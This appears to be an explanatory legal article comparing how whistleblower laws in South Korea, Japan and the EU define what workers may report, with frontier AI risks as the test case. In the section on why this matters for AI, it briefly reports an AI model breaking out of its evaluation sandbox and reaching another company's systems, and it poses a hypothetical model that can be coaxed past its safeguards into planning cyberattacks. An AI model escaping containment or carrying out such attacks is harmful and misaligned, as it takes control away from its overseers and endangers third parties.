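# Whistleblower protection for frontier AI risks: listed-law and public-interest tests compared

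## The question of what a worker may report

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by a person who learned of it through their work. An accountant who tells the tax authority about false invoices is a whistleblower, and so is an engineer who warns a regulator that a bridge is close to failing. Most countries have some legal protection for whistleblowers against their employers, but only a few have a law devoted to it, according to Chalouat, Carrión-Crespo and Licata's *Law and practice on protecting whistle-blowers in the public and financial services* (2019), a working paper for the International Labour Organization. Legislators have often acted after a disaster. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation from a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes laws that followed fatal accidents in which staff had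 known of the problem but had been too frightened to speak or had not known whom to tell, or sometimes had warned in time and nobody acted.

A whistleblower law determines whom it protects, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what they can claim if their employer punishes them anyway. Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors and former staff. Some protect a report to a regulator but not one to a journalist. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, workers who are punished can usually sue or complain to a government agency, which can lead to compensation or getting their job back. This section covers what people may report, which lawyers call the law's material scope. A worker who belongs to the protected group and goes to the right authority still has no claim if the report is about a subject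 the law doesn't cover.

All these laws forbid retaliation, which is dismissal or any other harm that an employer does to a worker because of a report. The Council of Europe's examples include demotion, punitive transfers, wage cuts and harassment. At AI companies, the harm can also include lost equity. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

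Much litigation is about the word "because", since an employer can nearly always give another reason for its actions. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for misconduct, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. In such disputes, the Council of Europe recommends that the employer should have to prove a different motive once the worker has shown reasonable grounds to suspect retaliation.

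### Four kinds of material scope

Material scopes differ most in how they treat conduct that no law forbids. The four main kinds of scope run roughly from narrow to broad.

A listed-law test protects reports about breaches of the statutes, or areas of law, that the whistleblower law names. Japan, South Korea and the European Union use this test. The EU's whistleblower directive protects information on the matters in its Article 2 (Özen, 2025, *Public Interest as a Parameter for Whistleblowing*). To find out whether a report qualifies, the worker has to identify the law that the employer broke and check whether it is listed.

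An any-law test has no list of covered laws. California's Labor Code, for example, protects workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. LawAI calls this the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The protection does not cover reports of lawful conduct, however dangerous.

Under a danger test, a worker's report need not involve a breach of law. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 uses similar wording but covers only government employees. The words "substantial" and "specific" can limit what a worker may report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that the same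 phrase in a proposed federal AI law would probably exclude reports about highly speculative future harms.

A general-interest test covers any threat or harm to the public interest, without listing the kinds of harm. France comes closest to this test among the countries compared here. The Council of Europe also defines a whistleblower in these terms and deliberately leaves "public interest" undefined. But it asks each state to specify what its own law covers, including at least violations of law and human rights and risks to public health, safety and the environment, so a state could follow this advice and still end up with a list.

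These four tests are not neatly nested. A price-fixing cartel breaks the law without endangering anyone's health, so an any-law test would cover it but a danger test alone would not. Legislators can avoid this gap by letting a report qualify under either test. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) summarises two US statutes for employees of federal contractors that cover both breaches of law connected with the contract and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

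The tests differ in whether they protect a worker who reports a danger that no rule forbids. Suppose a company stores used lithium batteries in a warehouse next to a school. The fire code limits how much petrol or solvent anyone may keep there, but it does not yet limit batteries. The company's own fire test shows that one burning pallet would fill the classrooms with toxic smoke. The managers carry on, and a technician sends the results to the fire service. If the company has broken no rule, a danger test or a general-interest test protects the technician, but a listed-law or any-law test does not.

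If the town did limit batteries in a by-law and the company exceeded the limit, an any-law test would also protect the technician. A listed-law test would still not protect her unless the national list included municipal fire by-laws. In another version, the warehouse is safe, but she learns that the owners have legally arranged for the business to go bankrupt and leave the town to pay for disposal. Only a general-interest test could protect that report, and a court would still have to agree that the public interest was at stake.

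### Reasonable belief

Most of these laws apply a "reasonable belief" standard, which protects the technician even if her belief proves wrong, as long as it was reasonable. Under the Council of Europe's version, a worker should not lose protection merely because she misread what she saw or because the threat never materialised. She does not need good motives either. The explanatory memorandum would withdraw protection only from someone who knowingly makes a false report.

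The material scope determines what the worker's belief must be about. A danger test requires a belief about danger, which a safety engineer has the training to judge, while a listed-law or any-law test requires a belief about a breach of law, which is a question for a lawyer. Chalouat and colleagues remark that a typical employee cannot be expected to know which specific law an employer is breaching.

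An any-law test with a reasonable-belief standard can also, oddly, favor workers who know less about the law. It would protect the technician if she reasonably but wrongly thought that the fire code covered batteries. If she read the code and found that it did not, she would lose that protection, because she would no longer believe that she was reporting a violation.

### Real laws mix the tests

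Few statutes use only one kind of test. The British law, section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, is a list of subjects that names no statutes. As the UK government summarises it, the section covers criminal offences, failures to comply with a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to health and safety, damage to the environment, and the covering up of any of these. The entries on crimes and legal obligations together come close to an any-law test, the entry on health and safety is a danger test, and most of the rest describe harms. The list is closed, so Parliament has to amend it to add a subject. It did so for sexual harassment with effect from 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*.

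The words "public interest" in a law do not reliably show which test it contains. South Korea's Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistle-blowers has them in its title but uses a list of statutes to define what a worker may report. In Britain, the phrase narrows the law by adding a condition. The worker must reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the listed failures. Özen points out that the EU directive has no such explicit condition, so a European worker reporting a listed matter does not have to argue separately that the report is in the public interest.

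The Japanese and Korean lists cover many subjects (food, health, safety, the environment and, in Korea, fair competition), but they leave out dangers that break no law. Chalouat and colleagues treat the lists as examples of a "no-loophole" approach, which is fair only as a description of the range of subjects.

### Why the choice matters for frontier AI

The battery warehouse example is slightly artificial, because in an old industry somebody has usually written a general safety duty that would cover it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, has far fewer such rules, and people who work on it have complained about the gap. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google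 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Neel Nanda. All four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

The letter's signatories wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. This is an objection to listed-law and any-law tests. A danger test might not satisfy the signatories either, because the risks they name vary widely. It would cover loss of control over autonomous AI systems if a worker could describe the danger specifically enough. Reports about the entrenchment of existing inequalities, which the letter also lists as a risk, would probably need a general-interest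 test.

The letter's signatories asked companies, rather than legislatures, to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and allow open criticism that respects trade secrets. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

One argument for treating AI staff as a special source of information is that they are the first to see the results when a developer tests a model before release. The letter's signatories said that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. In the United States, giving the government access to a model before release is still voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework through which developers can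 show the government certain models early, but it states that the framework creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Six large companies have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may eventually have something to report too, but for now staff can be the only people in a position to report a worrying result.

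The remaining argument is that law tends to lag behind technology. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts found these lawful until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. Bullock and Arnold then imagine a developer whose routine safety evaluation shows that a new model, with a little coaxing to get past its safeguards, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds protections that its staff think anyone could bypass, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a catastrophe, because some US criminal statutes are very broad. Before a catastrophe, when a warning would be useful, it is highly uncertain whether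 the company's conduct is illegal.

Something similar later happened in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the risk in advance and told a government body, and they find it unclear whether US law would have protected that person. Breaking into another company's systems may well be an offence, but the employee would have been warning about an inadequately secured test environment, and running one does not obviously breach any law or rule.

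Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks the gap is narrower. He told TechTarget, in *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, that about 45 US states, including California, recognise a public policy exception, a judge-made rule that limits an employer's freedom to dismiss workers. He thinks it should protect a developer who has a valid concern about catastrophic impact, without requiring proof of a violation. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, was more pessimistic about federal law in the same article. He said a worker might be protected for reporting that the company lied to investors about a risk, but not for reporting the risk itself. Kohn may be right about what a court would eventually decide, but an employee has to choose whether to speak before any court has ruled, and LawAI observes that outcomes under such judge-made rules are hard to predict,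 even with a lawyer's help.

Trade-secret law makes the choice even harder. Since 2016, a US statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an engineer who hands over confidential test results to show a danger that breaks no law.

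Legislators have closed part of the gap since 2024. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable models, so some conduct that was previously only worrying is now a breach. California's SB 53 protects certain reports of catastrophic risk. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would apply a danger test to reports by AI staff across the United States. It was still pending in early November 2026, after its sponsor tried in late September to speed it through the Senate, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

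## South Korea: an annex of listed statutes

South Korea first gave whistleblowers legal protection in 2001, but only for reporting corruption in the public sector. People who reported other threats to health or the environment had no comparable protection. One of them, a civilian employee of the US forces in Seoul, revealed that the army had poured formaldehyde into the Han River. The commander admitted it and apologised, and the army then refused to renew the employee's contract. In its official article-by-article commentary, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission uses the case to explain why the country needed a second law. That law, the Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistle-blowers (often translated as the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act), took effect on 30 September 2011.

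### What counts as an act detrimental to the public interest

Under Article 2, a report must concern an "act detrimental to the public interest", which has a much narrower meaning in law than in ordinary use. The conduct must harm one of the interests named in the Act. It must also breach a statute listed in the annex, and the breach must carry a criminal penalty or certain administrative sanctions under that statute.

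The original text, in the Ministry of Government Legislation's *공익신고자 보호법* (2011), named five interests: health, safety, the environment, consumer interests and fair competition. Since 1 May 2018 the Act has also covered public interests "equivalent" to these. The Commission explains that the five fixed fields left out newer kinds of harm. The conduct must still breach a listed statute, so the addition did not create a general-interest test. The statutes in the new sixth field include one on defence procurement and one on fair hiring. Under the hiring law, an employer who does not properly tell applicants how to get their documents back faces a fine of up to 3 million won, and the Commission gives this failure as an example of an act detrimental to the public interest.

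The interest condition mostly excludes paperwork violations. The Commission doubts that a company harms any of the six interests by merely missing a deadline for reporting to an agency, even when a listed statute imposes the duty.

Criminal penalties are those in Article 41 of the Criminal Act, such as imprisonment, fines and confiscation. Article 3 of the Act's enforcement decree recognises four kinds of administrative sanction:

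- cancelling or withdrawing a licence, approval, certification or registration;
- suspending a business, an activity or a qualification;
- ordering someone to take a particular step, such as correcting a violation, closing a facility or publicising the violation;
- demanding money because of a violation, through a penalty surcharge or an administrative fine.

This is a broad range, and even a duty that a regulator can enforce only by corrective order qualifies. The regulator need not have imposed any sanction, as long as the statute provides for one. But a prohibition with no sanction behind it does not count. The Labor Standards Act, which is in the annex, prohibits bullying at work but provides a fine only where the bully is the employer. So a report about bullying by a manager or colleague, the Commission says, is not a public interest report. A Korean worker therefore has to read a statute's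 penalty chapter as well as its prohibitions. (Japan's law has a similar requirement.)

The Act is less strict about timing and proof. A report may concern an act that has not happened yet if there is reason to fear that it will. In 2019 the Seoul Administrative Court held that a report can qualify even if investigators later find no listed act, provided that an ordinary person, judging objectively at the time, could reasonably have inferred that there might be one. An engineer could thus warn about a product before its release, but the act she fears must be a sanctionable breach of a listed statute. It is less clear whether the judgment helps someone who gets the facts right but misreads the annex, for example by assuming, as an ordinary person might well do, that the Act covers bullying by a manager.

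The engineer also cannot get official confirmation of her status. Jeon Hyun-hee, a legislator who used to chair the Commission, has introduced a bill that would let whistleblowers apply for a certificate, according to Segye Ilbo's *與 전현희 “공익신고자, 국가가 공식 인정해야”…인정·확인서 발급제 첫 도입 추진*. A certificate would help in a later trial or disciplinary hearing, but the person would already have made the report by then.

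### How the annex grew

| Date | Statutes listed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2011 | 180 | The Act named 11 and its decree 169 |
| 25 January 2016 | 279 | 100 additions; two statutes merged into one |
| 1 May 2018 | 284 | 5 additions, including the hiring law and the Capital Markets Act |
| 20 November 2020 | 467 | 182 additions, 4 more from splitting existing statutes, 3 repealed statutes removed |
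| 20 April 2021 | 471 | 4 labour and education statutes |
| August 2026 | 497 | Civic groups' count |

The figures up to 2021 come from the Commission, which still counted 471 statutes in June 2023. The last figure comes from civic groups that want to abolish the list, and OhmyNews reported it in *공익신고자보호법안, 포괄주의 도입해야*.

The 2021 additions to the annex extended protection to people who report an employer for using assault, threats or confinement to force staff to work, or for making pregnant women work night shifts, according to Moon's *Strengthening Protection for Whistleblowers Reporting Admission Fraud and Forced Labor*. The Labor Standards Act was already decades old when the National Assembly wrote the first annex, but it stayed off the list for another nine and a half years. New technology and new kinds of wrongdoing therefore did not cause this gap in protection.

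The 2020 expansion added the Sexual Violence Punishment Act and many other statutes. Moon's *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled* links the expansion in its headline to the Nth Room case, in which the operators of online chat rooms sold videos of the sexual abuse of women and girls. The case was in the news at the time, but it can hardly have been the only reason for adding 182 statutes at once. The Cabinet approved the amendment for promulgation in May 2020, but workers had to wait six months for the new list to take effect.

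In August 2026, almost fifteen years after the Act took effect, the civic groups complained that the annex still left out embezzlement, breach of trust and abuse of authority. The Act can therefore protect an employee who reports a careless job advertisement, but not one who reports that a director is embezzling from the company.

The dates are good evidence that the list lags, but much weaker evidence of how many people the lag has hurt. In the doctoral thesis *공익신고제도의 개선 방안에 관한 연구*, Lee (2026) examined 161 cases that whistleblowers had brought to the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, along with 12 court judgments and official decisions. Lee concludes that the Act's scope is too narrow. But the people in these cases had asked for help, and Lee accepts that they are not statistically representative, so we cannot infer from the thesis how often the annex was the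 obstacle.

If no statute addresses a danger from a new technology, whistleblower protection has to wait until the Assembly passes a law with a sanction in it and then adds that law to the list. The labour statutes only had to be added to the list.

### The AI Basic Act and the annex

For AI, South Korea has at least started on the first part. Its AI Basic Act dates from January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Yang Seung-yeop, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), calls it the second such law in the world and thinks it leans more towards promoting the industry than protecting rights. Its articles on government master plans, a presidential council and an AI Safety Institute deal with the state's own work, so they give companies little to breach (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The duties on companies concern high-impact, generative and high-performance AI, according to the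 law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026). High-performance AI is the category closest to frontier AI.

None of this helps a whistleblower under the 2011 Act unless the annex includes the AI Basic Act. The 471 statutes listed in June 2023 cannot have included it, because it did not exist yet. The civic groups' count is 26 higher, but OhmyNews does not name the additions, so the AI Basic Act may or may not be among them. If it is not, an employee who reports a breach of it is protected only if the same conduct breaches a listed statute. This applies even if the breach is obvious and the ministry later fines the company.

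If the annex does include the AI Basic Act, the reported breach must also carry a sanction that the whistleblower decree recognises. Shin & Kim refer to administrative fines and corrective orders under the Act, and the decree recognises both. A report of a breach that carries either would qualify, while a report that a company had ignored one of the Act's general principles would fail if no sanction was attached. A breach would still be liable to a fine during a grace period if the ministry merely held back from fining companies while they adjusted. A delay in the legal power to fine would matter more, though a report would still qualify if the ministry could already issue a corrective order for the breach.

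The Commission's doubts about paperwork might also apply to some AI duties. Kim and Omar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a critique from the US think tank ITIF, argue that the AI Basic Act's computing thresholds, labelling rules and reporting duties create administrative work without making companies properly accountable. A developer that had failed to file a safety report could claim that it had merely missed a deadline. The whistleblower could reasonably reply that the Commission's own examples of acts detrimental to the public interest include two failures to report a danger, one by an employer who hid a worker's broken bone from the labour ministry and one by a business that did not report a dangerous defect in its product.

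If the annex does not list the AI Basic Act, the second example may be the most useful entry for AI staff. Under the Framework Act on Consumers, a business must tell the responsible ministry when it learns of a serious defect in something it has supplied to consumers, if the defect harms or could harm their life, body or property. A business that fails to report can be fined up to 30 million won. This works a bit like a danger test inside a listed-law test, because failing to report the defect is illegal even if the defect itself is not.

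An employee could try to rely on this duty if a company knew that its chatbot was encouraging users to hurt themselves and kept quiet. A court would first have to accept that an AI service can have a "defect" in the relevant sense. The duty concerns things already supplied to consumers and harm to those consumers, so it would be much harder to apply to a model that only the developer's staff can use, or to one that helps a customer attack somebody else.

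Other listed statutes cover narrower problems. The Sexual Violence Punishment Act might apply to sexual images of real people made with AI, and the competition statute might apply to a dominant AI company that abuses its position. Yang Seung-yeop points out that the Personal Information Protection Act gives people rights of consent and information concerning AI. But even if that statute is in the annex, privacy rights would do little for an engineer who thinks a model could escape its developer's control.

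### Whether to replace the list

Koreans call the present approach *yeolgeojuui* (열거주의, enumeration) and the main alternative *pogwaljuui* (포괄주의, comprehensive coverage). Shin Jang-sik, a legislator from the Rebuilding Korea Party, has introduced a bill to replace the list with a test of whether the reported conduct harmed the public interest. The National Assembly put the bill on its fast track on 25 September 2025. OhmyNews reports that at a press conference on 26 August 2026, Shin said the 330 days allowed by that procedure had run out, and he and the civic groups called for a vote of the full Assembly.

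Yang Seong-woo, who heads the whistleblower centre at People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said that under the new test the law itself would name the areas that society must protect, such as life, safety, health and the environment. A report would qualify if the conduct harmed one of them, so new kinds of harm would be covered without amending the law. On this description, the proposal is closer to a danger test, with the environment added, than to a general-interest test. Its breadth would depend largely on whether the final text kept the phrase about "equivalent" public interests. The annex currently limits what that phrase can cover, and without the annex it would be open-ended.

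Lee also recommends comprehensive coverage and cites the whistleblowing campaigner Lee Ji-moon, who drew the same conclusion from the declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024. Lee Ji-moon thinks wrongdoing inside closed, high-risk organisations is too rarely reported. Lee gives Britain, Germany and the EU as examples of places that judge the conduct itself, regardless of which statute it breached. The EU is a doubtful example, since its directive also limits reports to listed areas of law.

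The Commission gives the main argument for a precise definition, which is that it has serious consequences. Anyone who reveals a whistleblower's identity faces up to five years in prison, and an employer who dismisses one faces up to three. People should be able to find out in advance when such penalties apply. A list also helps the worker somewhat, because once she has found the right statute and its sanction, little is left to dispute.

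The Act's definition of retaliation, however, is open-ended. It includes "other" disadvantages, catch-all wording that the Commission defends as a way to reach measures legislators did not foresee. Some retaliation is also a crime. If an open definition of retaliation is certain enough for employers, it is hard to see why certainty requires a closed list of what whistleblowers may report.

The Commission regards the length of the list as a question of legislative policy and expects additions when the need arises. Replacing the list does not seem to be a priority for its chair, Chung Il-yeon. The plans he set out for whistleblowers in July 2026 were about rewards, including removing the cap on them, according to Yang Ga-hee's *정일연 권익위원장 "청탁금지법 시행 10년…개정 방향 정리할 때"*.

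## Japan: listed statutes backed by penalties

Japan passed its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004, several years before South Korea's law. It followed a series of scandals, beginning around 2000, in which companies had mislabelled food or concealed vehicle defects. Workers or other insiders often exposed the wrongdoing, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's expert panel (2024) in *公益通報者保護制度検討会 報告書*. The Act was therefore conceived as a consumer protection measure, and the panel still cites that purpose to explain its narrow material scope.

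### What counts as a reportable fact

The Act protects only reports of a "reportable fact", which must meet two conditions under Article 2(3) (*Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2004, English text from Japanese Law Translation).

The first filter is a list of about 500 laws, close to Korea's 497. An appended table names seven, including the Penal Code, the Food Sanitation Act and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, and a Cabinet Order adds the rest. The Cabinet may add only laws that protect life, health, consumers, the environment, fair competition or other interests of citizens. The list excludes local ordinances.

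Second, the listed law must make the conduct a crime or punish it with an administrative fine, which is a non-criminal money penalty. Conduct also qualifies if it would justify an official order and disobeying that order would carry either penalty.

In 2007 a report to a local health centre revealed that a confectioner had not recalled ice cream in which tests had found coliform bacteria. The case passes the first filter because the Food Sanitation Act is in the table, and the second because selling food that fails the official safety standards is a crime under that law. An employee who reported the ice cream would qualify. If the ice cream had met the official standards and failed only the company's own stricter test, there would have been no crime and therefore no reportable fact.

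The Whistleblower Protection Act, itself a listed law, shows how a breach can qualify when only disobeying a later order is punished. A company with more than 300 workers must appoint someone to handle internal reports. Failing to do so is not a crime, but the government can recommend the appointment and then order it, and a company that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 300,000 yen. An employee can therefore report the missing appointment at once, before any official has acted. The same article requires the company to set up a proper system for handling reports. For this duty, the government can only recommend a change and publicise a refusal, so a report that the company has no such system does not qualify. In Korea, by contrast, a breach qualifies if the government has the power to order a correction.

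The Act is more generous about proof. A worker who reports inside the company need only think that a reportable fact has occurred or is about to occur. To report to a regulator, she needs either reasonable grounds or a written statement with her name, address and reasons. The panel considers this mild by international standards. To report to a journalist, she needs reasonable grounds and must meet a further condition, such as having a well-founded fear of dismissal if she reports elsewhere. A danger that may be years away is unlikely to count as "about to occur".

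### The amendments of 2020 and 2025

The second filter originally covered only crimes and breaches that could eventually lead to criminal punishment. The 2020 amendment, in force since June 2022, added conduct that leads to an administrative fine. Legislators had left such conduct out in 2004 because they considered it minor and procedural. One argument for the change came from a 2018 case in which a carmaker had let unqualified staff carry out final inspections and then, after the transport ministry told it to improve, skipped part of the inspection on some cars. The penalty was an administrative fine of 32.1 million yen, even though a badly inspected car can kill someone.

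In July 2018, government advisers provisionally agreed to cover at least every breach for which a statute expressly provides an administrative measure, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *通報対象事実の範囲について* (2018). That would have brought Japan close to the Korean rule. The advisers also saw no reason to exclude local ordinances. The Diet, Japan's parliament, adopted neither idea.

The 2025 amendment took effect on 1 December 2026 (Maekawa, 2026, *改正公益通報者保護法12月施行 内部告発者、懲戒なら刑事罰 特定禁止、外部通報も保護*). It did not change the list or the penalty requirement, and neither is among the main changes described in *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act* (Abe, Johns and Fukazawa, 2025). Courts must now presume that a dismissal or disciplinary measure within a year of a report is retaliation. Such retaliation is also a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison or a fine of 300,000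 yen for the person responsible and a fine of up to 30 million yen for the company.

The new penalties also slightly widen the Act's material scope. Because the Act is on its own list, every penalty the Diet adds to it creates another reportable fact. Failure to make the required appointment became reportable, as the panel had foreseen. On the wording of Article 2(3), the retaliatory dismissal of a whistleblower did too, so a colleague who reports the dismissal can also claim protection.

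### Why listing the AI Promotion Act would not be enough

Japan's Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act provides for a government headquarters, a national plan and guidelines. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. The state can study cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance and advice. The Act contains no crimes, fines or orders backed by penalties.

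Adding the AI Promotion Act to the Cabinet Order would not by itself make breaches of the Act reportable, because the Act does not punish them. For example, if a company refused to cooperate with a government inquiry into its model, it would breach the Act, but an employee who could prove this would still not have a reportable fact. The Diet would first have to create a penalty. The Act might also not qualify for listing, since the Cabinet may list only laws that protect citizens' interests and this one is mainly about promoting research and industry.

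The government left this gap deliberately. When it drafted the 2004 Act, it considered dangers that the law did not regulate or left to voluntary effort, but excluded them because people disagree about how to assess such risks, which would have made it unclear which reports qualified. People disagree about frontier AI risks in much the same way, but that disagreement is also a reason to want evidence from the people who have seen the test results.

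Some conduct by AI companies could still breach a listed law that carries penalties:

- **Computer crime.** The Penal Code punishes making malware, obstructing a business by damaging its computers, and computer fraud. These crimes require intent, which a developer would probably lack if its model attacked someone unexpectedly.
- **Negligence.** The Penal Code also punishes professional negligence that causes death or injury, with no need for intent. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a danger test, but the crime is complete only once somebody is hurt. A worker who warned earlier would have to argue that the injury was about to happen.
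- **Personal data.** The regulator can order a company to stop giving people's data to others without the consent that the law requires, and disobeying the order is a crime. This could cover the misuse of training data, but not a model's dangerous capabilities.
- **Investors.** The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act is in the table and punishes serious falsehoods in securities filings. It could protect someone who reports that a listed company lied to its shareholders about a safety problem, though not someone who reports the problem alone.

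Product-safety laws are natural candidates for the Cabinet Order, but they mostly cover physical goods, so they would apply more readily to a household robot than to a model that customers use online.

### The debate about the list

The expert panel reviewed both filters in 2024. Its members included law professors, practising lawyers and representatives of business, trade unions and consumers. The panel's report sets out the competing opinions without attributing them.

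The critics thought it unreasonable for a worker's protection to depend on whether a law was listed, because unlisted laws also contain important rules. They proposed a "negative list", under which every law would count unless the Act excluded it. The panel says Britain and France take this approach, while Germany and Korea list the covered laws. Lee, the Korean researcher, had put Germany in the other group. Critics of the requirement that a breach carry a penalty argued that such breaches are not always more important than those without one.

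The panel kept both filters for three reasons. It feared that covering laws with other purposes would weaken the Act's connection with consumers. It thought that without a list, workers, companies and regulators would find it harder to tell which reports qualified. And it expected that dropping the penalty requirement would bring in so many reports that companies and regulators would struggle to handle the serious ones. It left any change to be considered carefully as the need arose.

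The argument from clarity is weaker than it sounds. The panel concedes elsewhere in the same report that deciding whether a whistleblower's report qualifies is not easy and sometimes takes considerable expertise, because there are about 500 laws and the conditions differ for each recipient. Some members wanted the authorities to use generative AI to help with the task. In a government survey for the 2016 financial year, 45.8% of workers who had thought about reporting a breach to their employer did not know what kind of breach it was.

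Uncertainty about what the Act covers also lets an employer punish a worker based on its own reading of the law. According to HeadTopics' *公益通報者保護法改正施行、フリーランス保護拡大も報復手段の穴は残る*, in 2024 the governor of Hyogo Prefecture identified an official who had accused him of bullying and suspended the official for three months, treating the accusations as defamatory and outside the Act. A court may later reject an employer's reading, but only after the worker has been punished.

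The workload argument is not overwhelming either. In the 2016 survey, about four in five companies with a reporting system said they already handled reports about non-criminal conduct. Since 2015, Japan's Administrative Procedure Act has also allowed anyone to ask a regulator to correct a breach of law, whether or not it carries a penalty, and the regulator must make any necessary inquiries. So regulators already have to deal with many of the reports that the panel was worried about, but the workers who send them have less protection.

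An earlier panel was more open to change. In December 2018 the Consumer Commission's *公益通報者保護専門調査会 報告書（概要）* (2018) advised that if the Act stopped requiring laws to have a particular purpose, it should also stop listing the covered laws and name only the excluded ones. This would bring the Act close to an any-law test, at least if the penalty filter were also removed. Such a test would cover a breach of the AI Promotion Act, but still not a danger that breaches no law.

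In 2018, the Consumer Affairs Agency mentioned another option, which was to keep the list and add a catch-all for other cases that seriously affect the public interest. Depending on its wording, the catch-all could have protected a warning about a lawful but dangerous model. The 2025 amendment requires another review about three years after it takes effect, so the question should come up again around the end of 2029.

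### Protection under general dismissal law

A worker whose report falls outside the Whistleblower Protection Act can still rely on ordinary employment law. Under Article 16 of the Labor Contracts Act, a dismissal is void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and is not appropriate by the standards of society. Article 15 applies a similar rule to disciplinary measures. The Whistleblower Protection Act expressly leaves both rules in place, and they apply whether or not anyone has broken a law. An engineer who loses her job after warning about a lawful danger can therefore argue that an honest warning is not a reasonable ground for dismissal.

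This is a real protection, but she cannot be sure of it in advance because the court will look at all the circumstances. The company will probably say that it dismissed her for revealing confidential information. The expert panel notes that courts readily treat taking documents as a ground for discipline, although several have held the discipline void after weighing circumstances in the whistleblower's favour.

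She also loses the protections specific to the Act. The one-year presumption does not apply, and her employer commits no crime under the Act by dismissing her. The company may be able to sue her for damages, which the Act would otherwise prevent. The Act bans agreements not to report, but only for reportable facts. If she had signed an agreement like the one OpenAI used, she would have to rely on general contract law to escape the part covering other facts. A freelancer would have even less protection, because the Labor Contracts Act covers only employees.

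A transfer is especially hard to challenge. Under a 1986 Supreme Court judgment, it is an abuse of the employer's rights only in special circumstances, such as when there is no business need, the motive is improper, or the hardship goes far beyond what workers normally have to accept. The panel adds that courts interpret business need loosely. A developer that wanted to silence a safety researcher could move her to another team, and she would probably have to accept the transfer unless she could prove the motive.

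## The European Union: listed areas of law and the AI Act

South Korea and Japan both have AI laws, but a worker who reports a breach of one may have no protection. The European Union also uses a listed-law test, but its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to deal with serious risks in general, and another article of the Act protects people who report that a developer has not done so. An engineer who reports that she thinks her company is ignoring an alarming test result may therefore be reporting a breach of law, even if no rule mentions the particular danger.

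### The list and the definition of a breach

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) required member states to pass laws by 17 December 2021 protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Article 2 covers breaches of the acts listed in an annex, which fall into ten areas: public procurement; financial services and money laundering; product safety; transport safety; the environment; nuclear safety; food safety and animal welfare; public health; consumer protection; and privacy, personal data and the security of computer networks. It also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances or relate to the internal market, such as breaches of competition law.

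The annex names many specific acts, including ones on ship recycling, trade in seal products and the safety of road tunnels. The Council of the European Union (2019) called it exhaustive in a note on the final compromise. Legislators normally have to add a new law to the annex for the Directive to cover it, as they did for the laws on crowdfunding and crypto-assets.

Unlike the Korean and Japanese laws, the Directive does not require a breach to carry a penalty. It covers any unlawful act or omission that relates to a listed EU act.

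Under Article 5, a breach also includes lawful conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the listed rules. Suppose the list included fire rules that capped the quantity of lithium batteries at any one site. The warehouse company might divide its building into two sites on paper, each just under the cap. It would then comply with the wording of the rules, but the technician could still report a breach. If there were no rules on batteries, she would have nothing to report, because there would be no purpose to defeat.

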